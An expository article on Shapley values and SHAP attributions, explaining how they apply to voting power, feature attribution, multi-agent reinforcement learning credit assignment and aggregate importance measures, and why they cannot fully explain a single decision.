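# What Shapley Attributions Can and Cannot Explain About a Single Decision

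## The Shapley value and what it means to explain a single decision

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a jointly produced result among those who produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve by acting together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". If the players enter a room one at a time, a player's Shapley value is the change in the group's payoff when that player walks in, averaged over all possible orders of entry.

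Machine learning researchers later adopted the rule to explain models. They treat the model's inputs, such as an applicant's income and age, as the players, and the model's output as the result to divide. Users often read the resulting numbers as the reasons for a single decision, such as why a bank's model turned down an applicant or why a robot braked at a particular moment. That reading needs care because the Shapley value is an average over groupings of players, most of which never occurred in the decision being explained.

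### The formula and its axioms

A cooperative game consists of a set $F$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$, the rule that gives each coalition a payoff. A coalition $C$ is any subset of the players, including the empty one. When player $i$ joins $C$, the payoff changes by $v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)$, which is the player's marginal contribution to that coalition. A player has one marginal contribution for each of the $2^{n-1}$ coalitions it could join, and they may all differ. The Shapley value combines them into a single number:

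$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr)$$

The fraction looks arbitrary until one counts orders. There are $n!$ ways for $n$ players to line up. In $|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!$ of them the members of $C$ come first, then player $i$, then everyone else. So the weight on each coalition is simply the share of orders in which player $i$ arrives to find exactly that coalition in the room. The same number is therefore a plain mean over joining orders:

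$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\bigl(v(P_i(O)\cup\{i\})-v(P_i(O))\bigr)$$

Here $O$ runs over all $n!$ orders and $P_i(O)$ is the set of players ahead of $i$. Kurz and Napel (2018) point out in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value* that the sum over coalitions takes less computation. With ten players it has 512 terms, while the mean over orders has more than 3.6 million. The mean over orders is easier to picture and to estimate from a random sample.

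Shapley's case for this particular average rests on four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the players' shares add up to the whole payoff, $v(F)-v(\emptyset)$.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same share.
- **Linearity:** if one game's payoffs are a weighted sum of the payoffs in two other games, each player's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in those games.
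- **Null player:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Texts differ on how many axioms there are. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists three, because Shapley's own efficiency axiom already covers null players. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, list four but call the null player axiom a consequence of the others. It does not follow from the others if efficiency takes the plain form above, because splitting the payoff equally among all players satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity but gives a null player the same share as everyone else.

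### A parliament and one of its votes

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a parliament of 100 seats. Parties A and B hold 49 each and party C holds 2. A bill needs 51 votes, and members vote with their party. The value function is 1 for a coalition that can pass a bill and 0 for one that can't.

No party can pass a bill alone, but any two can, since even 49 and 2 make 51. So in every joining order, the second party to join makes the coalition large enough to pass a bill, and the first and third add nothing. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, which gives each a Shapley value of 1/3. The sum over coalitions also gives 1/3. Party C, for example, adds 1 when it joins A alone or B alone, each with weight 1/6, and adds 0 when it joins nobody or both A and B.

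Two seats carry as much voting power as 49. As a description of the rules, that is correct, if surprising.

Suppose A and B vote yes on a bill and C votes no, so the bill passes 98 to 2. C did nothing to help it pass, but its Shapley value is still 1/3 because the calculation doesn't use how the parties voted.

This suits the formula's purpose. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) defines the value as an "a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player". Shapley and Shubik (1954) applied it to voting in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, with the design of legislatures in mind. Someone designing a legislature must judge its rules before knowing which bills will come up or who will support them, so a measure that depended on one day's votes would not have helped.

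In Kurz and Napel's version of the Shapley value, information about a single decision is lost when the shares are averaged over all possible voting patterns. The parties vote in random order, and each may vote yes or no. A party is pivotal if the result is still open before its vote and certain after it. When A and B vote yes and C votes no, A is pivotal in half of the orders, B in the other half, and C in none, so their shares are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Averaging over all eight patterns of yes and no, weighted equally, gives each party 1/3. C's share is 1/2 in each of the four patterns where it sides with one large party against the other, 1/3 in each of the two unanimous ones, and 0 in the two where A and B agree against it.

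Equal weights aren't necessary. Kurz and Napel prove that the average chance of being pivotal matches the Shapley value in every game exactly when the votes are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a voting pattern depends only on how many players vote yes. Real parties rarely vote this way. If A and B always vote together against C, then C never decides the outcome, but its Shapley value is still 1/3.

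### From voting power to SHAP

The Shapley value's use in machine learning began with a criticism of explanation methods that masked one input at a time. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gave the example of "1 OR 1", an expression that is true if at least one input is 1. If either input is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1 because the other input is visible, so a method that masks inputs one at a time assigns no importance to either.

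Their remedy was to mask every subset of the features. The feature values become the players, and a coalition's payoff is the expected prediction given only the values in that coalition, minus the expected prediction given none. Suppose a model computes the OR of two binary inputs, and all four input combinations are equally likely. The expected result is 3/4. If both inputs are 1, knowing either one raises the expected result to 1, so each input alone has a payoff of 1/4, and so do both together. Each input's Shapley value is therefore 1/8, and the two add up to the 1/4 difference between the actual prediction and the expected one.

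Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, extended the method, which by then covered regression models as well, from single predictions to overviews of a whole model, which show the average contribution of each feature value. The name under which most people know the approach came three years later. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They observed that six existing methods shared one form. One of the six was LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction. Each method explains an output with a baseline plus one number per feature:

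$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i z'_i$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. They then asked which numbers $\phi_i$ have three properties. Local accuracy requires the baseline and the attributions to add up to the model's actual output. Missingness requires an absent feature to get zero. Consistency concerns a change of model: if a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other features are doing, its attribution must not fall. Only the Shapley values have all three. In SHAP the baseline $\phi_0$ is the model's expected output before any feature is known, and the attributions lead from there to the output for this input.

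Lundberg and Lee also introduced faster ways to estimate Shapley values. One, Kernel SHAP, estimates them with a weighted linear regression and needs fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy.

The uniqueness result holds only for a fixed treatment of absent features. A different value function gives different Shapley values for the same model and input, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the choice of value function as often the most consequential one in the method.

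### Local attribution, aggregate attribution and three averages

A local attribution is a set of Shapley values for one prediction or one state. Unlike the parliamentary power index, it uses a value function that depends on the actual input. For example, the parliament can be treated as a model whose inputs are the three parties' votes and whose output is 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails. The bill passes in half of the eight equally likely voting patterns, so the average output, which serves as the baseline, is 1/2. When A and B vote in favour and C votes against, the output is 1, and the Shapley values divide the difference of 1/2 among the three votes.

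Party C's no vote lowers the expected result by 1/4 if C joins first or second, and by nothing if it joins last, because A and B have already decided the result. C's average contribution is therefore −1/6, while A and B get +1/3 each. These numbers do describe this vote, relative to the other seven patterns, and C's opposition now appears as a negative number. Computing them required a new game based on the votes the parties cast.

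It also took a second kind of averaging. In their 2014 paper Štrumbelj and Kononenko write the local contribution of feature $i$, for features that vary independently, as

$$\phi_i(x)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\sum_{w}p(w)\,\bigl(f(x_{P_i(O)\cup\{i\}},w)-f(x_{P_i(O)},w)\bigr)$$

Here $f(x_C,w)$ is the model's output on a composite input, which takes its values from the real input $x$ for features in $C$ and from another input $w$ for the rest. The sum over $O$ averages over coalitions, as in every Shapley value. The sum over $w$ averages over the reference distribution, which supplies values for the absent features because a model usually can't run with some of its inputs missing.

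An aggregate attribution also averages over many predictions or many runs of an agent. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, for instance, average the contribution of one feature value across all the inputs that have it. In the OR example, the first input gets 1/8 when both inputs are 1. It gets 3/8 when it is 1 and the second is 0, since it alone makes the expression true. The aggregate for "first input is 1" is therefore 1/4, which is wrong for both predictions. This problem doesn't arise in a linear model with independent features, because a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its distance from its mean, whatever the other features are.

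For systems that act, some vocabulary from reinforcement learning is necessary. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and finds itself in a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses, given as a probability for each action in each state. An episode is one complete run from start to finish. The return is the total reward from a given moment $t$ on, often with later rewards discounted:

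$$G_t=R_{t+1}+\gamma R_{t+2}+\gamma^2R_{t+3}+\dots$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The return of one episode is a fact about that episode. The expected return from a state is a mean over all the episodes that could follow from it under the policy. An attribution that divides up expected return thus has an average over episodes built into its payoff, even if it concerns a single state.

### Three questions about one decision

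Someone who asks why a system made a particular decision may want to know what moved the output away from the usual one, what change would have altered it, or what actually caused it. These questions can have different answers even in very small examples.

A local Shapley attribution is designed to explain how a model's output for one case differs from its usual output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko open their 2010 paper with a simpler kind of attribution that has the same purpose, for a passenger on the Titanic. Overall, 32% of passengers survived, and the model gave this one a 67% chance of surviving. Being female pushed the estimate up, while travelling third class and being an adult pushed it down. These effects are relative to passengers in general. If she were compared only with other women, a Shapley attribution for her sex would be zero, because filling in that feature from the reference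 group would never change it. For this reason, *The Explanation Game* (2019) treats attributions as contrastive explanations, in which the person who wants the explanation should choose the comparison deliberately. Features can have nonzero attributions even when the output is average. In another of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's examples, a linear model's output equals its average, 4, and the two features have attributions of +1 and −1.

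People affected by a decision often care more about what would have altered it. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) starts from the observation that in many applications the core question is how to change the inputs to get a desired outcome. That calls for a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had a named thing been different and the rest stayed as it was. For the vote in which A and B beat C, the different calculations give:

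| Party and vote | Shapley value of the voting rules | Share of orders in which it was pivotal | Local attribution | Result if it alone had switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, yes | 1/3 | 1/2 | +1/3 | Bill fails |
| B, yes | 1/3 | 1/2 | +1/3 | Bill fails |
| C, no | 1/3 | 0 | −1/6 | Bill still passes |

C's local attribution is half the size of A's, but the outcome would have been the same if C had decided differently. In "1 OR 1", both inputs have positive attributions, but changing either one alone doesn't change the output. So a rejected loan applicant who sees a large negative attribution for income can't conclude that a higher income would have brought approval.

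An actual cause is something that brought about a particular outcome in a particular case, rather than something that tends to bring it about. A natural first test is whether the outcome would have changed if the possible cause had been different. In the 98-to-2 vote, A and B pass this test. If all three parties had voted yes, however, none would pass the test, because no party could have defeated the bill by switching alone. Yet the bill would still have passed because parties voted for it. More careful definitions of causation, and graded measures such as degree of responsibility, exist partly to deal with cases like this.

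The explanation also depends on whether someone wants to explain the model's estimate or the passenger's survival. The Titanic model raised its estimate because the passenger was a woman. Whether she survived because she was a woman depends on what happened at the lifeboats, which the data set does not record.

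## Crediting agents in a team across many episodes

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn to act in a shared environment. Agents that cooperate often receive one reward for the whole team, so a developer can see how well the team did but not which agents were responsible. The Shapley value can be used to divide that reward among the agents, treating them as the players and the reward as the payoff.

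*Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) tested this approach in two simulated games. The values ranked the agents sensibly, but the paper concluded that Shapley values give only general explanations and can't explain a single run or justify a precise action, because they are averages over many episodes and random episodes can't be compared with one another. The values are averages because the paper defines them that way, but whether episodes can be compared depends on how the simulations are run, and later researchers have run them differently.

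### Estimating a contribution by simulation

A coalition's payoff in this game is the team's expected reward from an episode in which only the coalition's members act as they learned to. Researchers have to estimate these payoffs by running episodes. Calculating Shapley values exactly also requires a payoff for every coalition, and the number of coalitions grows from 8 with three agents to more than a million with twenty.

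Heuillet and colleagues therefore used Monte Carlo estimation, which replaces a full average with the average of a random sample. For agent $i$, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random coalition that includes agent $i$.
2. Run an episode with this coalition and record the team's reward, $r^m_{+i}$.
3. Take agent $i$ out, run another episode and record the reward, $r^m_{-i}$.
4. Subtract the reward without agent $i$ from the reward with it.
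5. Do this $M$ times and average the differences.

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(r^m_{+i}-r^m_{-i}\bigr)$$

Estimating each agent's value takes $2M$ episodes, so a team of $n$ takes $2Mn$. On a six-core desktop processor, estimating the values for a team of five took about one hour with $M=100$ and ten hours with $M=1{,}000$. The method saves little for very small teams. With $M=1{,}000$, three agents take 6,000 episodes, compared with 8,000 for running all 8 coalitions 1,000 times each. For ten agents, the numbers are 20,000 and about a million.

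The paper's pseudocode mistakenly runs the coalition that includes agent $i$ both times, although the text describes the intended version. A program that followed the pseudocode would compare each team with itself, so every agent's value would tend to zero as $M$ grew. Most individual differences would still be nonzero, because the same team can do well in one episode and badly in the next.

The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight. The correct way to draw a random coalition, as *RelShap* (2026) spells out, is therefore to pick the number of other players uniformly and then pick a group of that size uniformly. If each teammate were instead included by a coin toss, agent $i$ in a team of six would join all five others in 1 draw out of 32 instead of 1 out of 6. The result would estimate a different measure, the Banzhaf value, and the agents' shares might not add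 up to the team's reward.

### Removing an agent

A party can stay out of a voting coalition, but an agent usually can't leave its environment so easily. The simulator expects an action from it at every step. Heuillet and colleagues tried three substitutes for an absent agent's actions. It could do nothing, act at random, or copy the action of a randomly chosen teammate in the coalition. (Copying has no clear meaning when the coalition is empty.)

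The choice of substitute can shift an agent's value by most of its size. In Harvest, one of the two games tested, agents gather apples from trees that stop producing if the agents strip them bare. Using a substitute that does nothing gave values that differed by 73.1 reward units on average from those given by a substitute that copies a teammate. Substitutes that act at random and those that copy a teammate gave values that differed by 20.5 units. The full team earned about 450 units, and five of its six agents contributed roughly 90 each.

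Values were higher when absent agents did nothing. Heuillet and colleagues attribute this to the damage that moving substitutes do by hitting the map's borders and stripping trees, and they recommend doing nothing as the most faithful method. The efficiency axiom suggests a different explanation. Under it, the agents' values add up to the full team's reward minus the reward when every agent is absent. The full team's reward is the same under all three methods because no agent is replaced. So if the values add up to less with random substitutes, a team made up entirely of random movers must earn more than a motionless one. That is plausible in Harvest, where a motionless team picks no apples and a randomly moving one picks some. On this reading, the two methods measure what an agent adds relative to different substitutes, one idle and one moving at random, and neither measures the agent's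 "true" contribution.

It can be unclear what "doing nothing" means for an agent. In *Rollout-based Shapley Values for Explainable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Ruggeri, Emanuelsson and colleagues applied a version of the same method to a mobile network whose antennas can raise, lower or hold their tilt. An antenna that holds its tilt still serves phones, so the researchers removed an antenna by cutting its transmission power to zero, which is not an action the antenna can choose.

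Researchers face the same choice with teams of language models. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared deleting an agent with replacing the model behind it, among other changes. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, deletion concentrated credit on agents the team can't run without, such as the orchestrator that assigns subtasks. Replacement spread credit more widely because it keeps every role filled. On a scale where 1 means equal credit, teams with a central orchestrator scored 0.580 under deletion and 0.929 under replacement.

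Lu and colleagues also tested a shortcut in which a language model estimates how the team would have done without an agent. On individual PlanCraft tasks, the estimates disagreed with actual runs in 30–52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the reduced team failed.

### Predators, prey and apples

In Heuillet and colleagues' other game, three predators chase one prey. They trained five models with the same settings. In the first experiment, each predator had a speed of 1.0 and the prey 1.3. Although the predators were identical, some caught the prey more often than others over 10,000 episodes, and their Shapley values followed the same ranking. Heuillet and colleagues trace the imbalance to the training method, which rewards all the predators equally no matter which one makes the catch.

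With $M=1{,}000$, the estimates differed by about 5% on average from values computed over all coalitions. The paper calls those values exact, but they are also estimates, based on 1,000 episodes per coalition.

The second experiment gave the predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0. Faster predators made more catches and had higher Shapley values. The estimates were off by about 8% for the medium and fast predators and by 53% for the slow one. The slow predator's Shapley value was close to zero, so even a small error was a large percentage of it. An error of one unit is 50% of a value of 2 but only 1% of a value of 100.

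Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three speeds but a different training method, and the predators' shares of the catches no longer reflected their speeds. The Shapley values, averaged over many moments and episodes, still matched those shares almost exactly, with a cosine similarity of 0.9987 (1 means identical proportions). The values therefore tracked what the trained agents did, even when their speeds did not predict it.

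Catches are an imperfect measure of a predator's contribution, though. A predator that drives the prey towards a teammate may never catch anything, and one reason to use Shapley values instead of counting catches is to credit this kind of help.

In Harvest, six agents shared a 39-by-15 map with 159 apples. Five had nearly equal values, and the sixth had a value close to zero. When the researchers watched it play, it wandered without picking apples and sometimes hit the border, which reduced the team's reward. They then removed it from the map. The reward stayed at about 450, and the other agents' values barely changed.

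A Shapley value near zero doesn't prove that an agent is superfluous, because the agent may help some coalitions and hinder others by the same amount. Taking the agent off the map directly tested its contribution to the full team.

The researchers also followed a team through its training, computing new Shapley values every 1,000 episodes. At episode 2,000 the rewards became less equal, and the Shapley values showed that one agent was contributing little. The values could not show whether the agents collected apples steadily or in bursts, because the payoff is the total reward of an episode, which does not depend on when the rewards arrive.

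### What lies behind an average of +0.6

As an example of the explanations their method provides, Heuillet and colleagues say that a player's contribution changes the team's reward by +0.6 on average. Suppose this number came from four comparisons for agent A, whose possible teammates are B and C.

| Teammates present | Reward with A | Reward without A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 4 | +10 |
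| B | 6 | 14 | −8 |
| C | 11 | 9 | +2 |
| B and C | 8.4 | 10 | −1.6 |
| **Average** | | | **+0.6** |

The average is not close to the difference in any of the four comparisons. The reward was higher with A in two of them and lower in the other two, and even the closest difference, +2, is more than three times the average.

More runs would make the average difference more precise, but they wouldn't make individual comparisons vary less. The four differences have a standard deviation of about 7.5, so their average has a standard error of about 3.8. With 1,000 comparisons and the same spread, the standard error would fall to about 0.24, but a single comparison would still typically differ from the average by about 7.5 units.

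It would also be a mistake to read the +10 as A's contribution to one episode. The rewards of 14 and 4 come from two separate episodes, which may have begun with the prey in different places. Each difference has two parts:

$$r_{+i}-r_{-i}=\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr]+(\varepsilon_{+}-\varepsilon_{-})$$

The bracket is the agent's marginal contribution to coalition $C$. The terms $\varepsilon_+$ and $\varepsilon_-$ are luck, meaning how far each episode's reward fell above or below the average for its coalition. A's marginal contribution might have been 3, with the other 7 due to luck. In the misprinted pseudocode, the bracket is always zero and only luck remains. Averaging over many pairs of runs cancels the luck, which is why the method needs so many, but it also removes whatever was particular to any one episode.

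### Why the values can't explain one run

The payoff $v(C)$ is an expected reward over everything that can vary between episodes. Even an exact Shapley value therefore can't depend on what happened in a particular episode, just as party C's power of 1/3 doesn't depend on how it voted.

With a different payoff, Shapley values can explain a single decision. Heuillet and colleagues adapted their formula from Štrumbelj and Kononenko's estimator for a single prediction, which holds one real input $x$ fixed and fills in different features around it. The adaptation replaces the model's output for $x$ with the reward from a fresh sample episode and has no counterpart to $x$, so it averages over situations.

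They also argue that episodes aren't comparable, because environments are random, agents don't always act the same way and conditions differ from run to run. This was true of their experiments, which ran the two episodes of each pair separately. But a simulator can start both runs from the same chosen state with the same random seed, as Ruggeri and colleagues do.

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, copy the whole environment at every step. In the original all agents act normally, and in the copy agent $i$ does nothing. Since both start from the same state, the two rewards are comparable. The agent's score is

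$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(r^t-r^t_{-i}\bigr)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in the evaluation. So the comparisons concern particular moments, but the final score is once again an average. The method is cheaper because it tests each agent only against the full team, and its scores correlate strongly with Shapley values. It counts only the immediate reward, however. One of its test environments is a warehouse that pays out only on delivery, so a robot that carries a shelf across the floor gets credit only at the step when it delivers.

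Comparable runs are harder to get outside simulators, because nobody can return a real warehouse to the same moment and run it again without one robot. Ruggeri and colleagues note that their method needs either full control of the environment or a learned model of how it behaves.

Heuillet and colleagues' wider claim, that Shapley values only give general explanations of a model, does not fully apply to feature attribution. A bank can run its model repeatedly on the same applicant's data, with different features filled in each time, so the comparisons all concern that applicant. Averaging over other applicants is a separate step, which *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) describes as one way to turn local values into global ones.

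### Newer ways to credit a team

Much recent work on teams of language models still averages over tasks, often for good reason. Lu and colleagues define a coalition's payoff as its expected score over a range of tasks because they want to know which agent to change in the system as a whole. Like Mahjoub and colleagues, they ask whether it is enough to remove one agent at a time from the full team. This simpler test mostly ranked agents much as Shapley values did, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on the kind of change. It did worse on a set of office tasks where two agents had the same role. As with the inputs in the "1 OR 1" problem, removing either agent made little difference, so the simpler test gave them almost no credit, whereas Shapley values also counted their usefulness in smaller coalitions.

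An average can also reveal indirect help. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes a system in which language models of different sizes propose strategies, judge one another's proposals and share a memory. On coding tasks, a small model had a relatively high Shapley value even though the system seldom chose it to produce the final answer, because its judgments and memories improved the others' work. That value is useful when deciding whether to keep the model, but it doesn't show whether the model's judgment made any difference on a given task.

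Some methods calculate values for individual moments and then average them. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) credits agents without using rewards, by measuring how an agent's action changes its teammates' choices. For example, if one agent opens a lock, its teammate may become more certain about which way to go. The method calculates this effect at every step, but an agent's final score is an average over all steps and over the orders in which the agents could have acted.

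Crediting agents for a single run requires a payoff based on that run. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) divides a system's score among its agents so that the shares add up to the total. If a failed run scores zero, the shares also add up to zero and may all be zero, which would not show a developer where the run went wrong. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) takes a completed run, masks out one agent while keeping the environment and the other agents as they were, and bases the agent's credit on the resulting change in reward. The paper presents this as an approximation of the Shapley value, but it uses only one of the agent's many marginal contributions, so two agents that did the same necessary job could both get no credit.

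In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) compute Shapley values from a single run. They use a language model to trace each scored part of the answer back to the agents' messages it drew on. A coalition earns the points for a part if its members' messages are enough to support that part. Suppose agent B finds the key evidence, agent E writes the answer from it, and three other agents write messages that the answer doesn't need. B and E then each get half the credit, and the others get none.

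In a medical question-answering team of three agents, the method needed 85.7% fewer model calls than an exhaustive Shapley calculation and ranked the agents similarly. But its values describe where the answer came from, and may not show what would have happened without an agent. If B had been absent, another agent might have found the same evidence. Jiang and colleagues report cases in which an agent's contribution doesn't match the damage caused by its failure, and they don't claim there is a single correct way to trace the messages.

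Other researchers do ask what would have happened. For example, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a failed run from a chosen step and includes a Shapley estimator for steps that interact. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) use Shapley values to divide the effect of one action in one run. In their simulated example, an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a clinician can override it, and the treatment fails. The researchers estimate that if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given a different treatment, the patient's treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding.

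Some of that effect would have come through the patient's condition, and the rest through later decisions the AI and the clinician made in response to the change. To divide the effect of these decisions between the agents, Triantafyllou and colleagues define a coalition as the agents who respond to the change, while the others repeat their actions from the actual run. Later decisions account for 45.6% of the total effect, and the larger part of that comes from the AI's responses.

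The calculation starts from the run that took place, so it avoids the limit that Heuillet and colleagues described, but it needs a causal model of how the patient would have fared under the other treatment. Two models can fit all the observed data equally well and still predict different outcomes for that treatment, so the researchers have to make assumptions about how chance affects the outcome. They acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice.

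## Averages of attributions over many predictions

In the predator and apple games, each agent had one Shapley value for thousands of episodes. A predictive model has a separate set of attributions for each prediction, so describing its general behavior requires combining them. The usual method is to average the absolute values of each feature's attributions over a data set and rank the features by the result. *φ-Table* (2025) describes such a ranking as the common format for reporting SHAP values for a whole model and points out that it omits direction, uncertainty and stability.

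*Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) ranks features by their average attributions for three models and merges the rankings into one. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, found that scientists often use these averages to choose which features to study further, such as 4 of 32 features of wastewater treatment plants. However, the averages describe a data set rather than a single prediction, and different ways of averaging can rank the same features in opposite orders.

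### Why signed attributions cancel

The simplest summary is the mean signed SHAP value. Suppose a model multiplies two independent inputs, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The average output is 0. Knowing one input leaves the expected output at 0, because the other is as likely to be negative as positive. The input revealed last is therefore credited with the whole output, and each input is last in half of the orders. Both inputs get +0.5 if their signs match and −0.5 if they differ. These cases are equally common, so both signed means are 0, even though the output depends on both inputs.

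The same cancellation happens in every model if two conditions hold. SHAP must fill in absent features from their conditional distribution, meaning the values they take in cases that share the known features. The analyst must also average over that same population. The payoff of coalition $C$ for input $x$ is then $v_x(C)=E[f(X)\mid X_C=x_C]$, and its average over all inputs is

$$E\bigl[v_X(C)\bigr]=E\bigl[E[f(X)\mid X_C]\bigr]=E[f(X)]$$

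This is the rule that the average of group averages, weighted by group size, equals the overall mean. The right-hand side is the same for every coalition, so the average payoff is $E[f(X)]$ both before and after feature $i$ joins $C$, and the feature's average marginal contribution is zero. The weights in the Shapley formula don't depend on the input, so the feature's average attribution, $E[\phi_i(X)]$, is also zero.

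Beechey and colleagues prove this result for the probability that an agent takes a given action (their Proposition 45). They average over the steady-state distribution, which gives the share of time the agent spends in each state. They also extend the result to predictions of the agent's return. In one of their examples, an agent is 10 miles from its goal half the time and 2 miles away the other half. The distance feature lowers the predicted return by 0.25 in one state and raises it by 0.25 in the other.

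The efficiency axiom alone does not prove this result, although Beechey and colleagues say the result follows from it. The axiom makes the features' averages add up to zero, but one feature could still average +1 and another −1. The formal proof by Beechey and colleagues relies on the argument about group averages.

Many SHAP programs instead fill in absent features from randomly chosen rows of the data, without regard to the known features. The signed mean is still zero if those rows come from the population that the analyst averages over, but for a different reason. Explaining applicant $x$ by comparison with applicant $w$ uses the same mixtures of their features as explaining $w$ by comparison with $x$, but in reverse. The two sets of attributions are opposites, so they cancel when every applicant serves equally often in both roles.

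A signed mean is therefore informative only if the averaged cases differ from the reference distribution. In the OR example, the average attribution for "first input is 1" is 1/4 because it covers only half of the possible inputs. The average over the other half, where the first input is 0, is −1/4.

### Size, accuracy and variance

The mean absolute SHAP value ignores the signs of the attributions, so positive and negative ones don't cancel. It is 0.5 for each input of the product model. It measures how far a feature moves the output on average, in the output's units, but it can be the same for a feature that often has a small effect and one that rarely has a large effect.

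Suppose a second model adds two independent inputs. The "rare" input is 0 in 99% of cases and +50 or −50, equally often, in the other 1%. The "everyday" input is always +1 or −1, also equally often. Each input's attribution equals its value because the model only adds and both inputs average zero. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.5 for the rare input and 1 for the everyday input. The everyday input therefore ranks higher, although the rare input has fifty times as much effect in 1% of cases.

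Generalising from one case to the whole model is also a mistake. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives the example of a feature whose attribution is $\cos(2\pi x_1)$. The attribution is zero when $x_1$ is 0.25, but the feature matters at most other values.

Neither mean uses the true outcomes, so neither can show whether a feature makes the predictions more accurate. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE, for Shapley additive global importance, to measure this. A coalition's payoff is the amount by which its features reduce the expected loss, a measure of prediction error, compared with always predicting the mean:

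$$v(C)=E\bigl[\ell(f_\emptyset,Y)\bigr]-E\bigl[\ell(f_C(X_C),Y)\bigr]$$

Here $Y$ is the true outcome, $\ell$ is the loss, and $f_C$ is the model's expected output given only the features in $C$. By the linearity axiom, a SAGE value is also a signed mean of the loss attributions in each case. These attributions don't have to cancel, because a useful feature reduces the loss on average.

For example, suppose someone uses the product model to predict fair coin tosses, coded as +1 and −1. It is right half the time. If the loss is squared error, always predicting 0 gives a loss of 1 per toss, while the model's loss is 0 when it is right and 4 when it is wrong. Each input gets +0.5 for the tosses the model gets right and −1.5 for those it gets wrong, so its SAGE value is −0.5. Its mean absolute SHAP value is still 0.5, because the model's outputs have not changed.

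SAGE can help find faults in data. When Covert and colleagues shifted every month by one in a bank's marketing data, the SAGE value of the month feature fell sharply. Their method also needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer model runs than averaging local attributions of the loss.

van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, use both levels of explanation for a model of relapse-free survival, built from data on 845 people with colorectal cancer. They use SAGE to divide the model's overall accuracy among genes, disease stage and other features, and local attributions to see which features matter for which patients. The division depends on assumptions about cause and effect. In a simulation, standard SAGE made genes half as important as disease state. A version that treated genes as a possible cause of disease state, but not the reverse, made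 them twice as important.

Shapley effects come from sensitivity analysis, which engineers use to find out which uncertain inputs account for the variation in a simulation's output. A coalition's payoff is the share of the output's variance that its inputs explain:

$$v(C)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(E[f(X)\mid X_C]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}$$

*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) explains that Shapley effects are easy to read as percentages because they are never negative and add up to one. If the output only records whether a system fails, the effects show which inputs account for variation in failure across all the simulated conditions, but they don't explain why a particular system, such as a satellite, failed.

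The four summaries give these results for the two models:

| Summary | Each input of the product model | Rare input | Everyday input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed SHAP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SAGE (squared error, model always right) | 0.5 | 25 | 1 |
| Shapley effect | 50% | 96% | 4% |

Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so Shapley effects give much more weight to large, rare changes than mean absolute SHAP does. As a result, the two measures rank the rare and everyday inputs in opposite orders. Neither ranking holds for every person. The rare input accounts for 96% of the variance but has no effect on the prediction for 99 people in 100.

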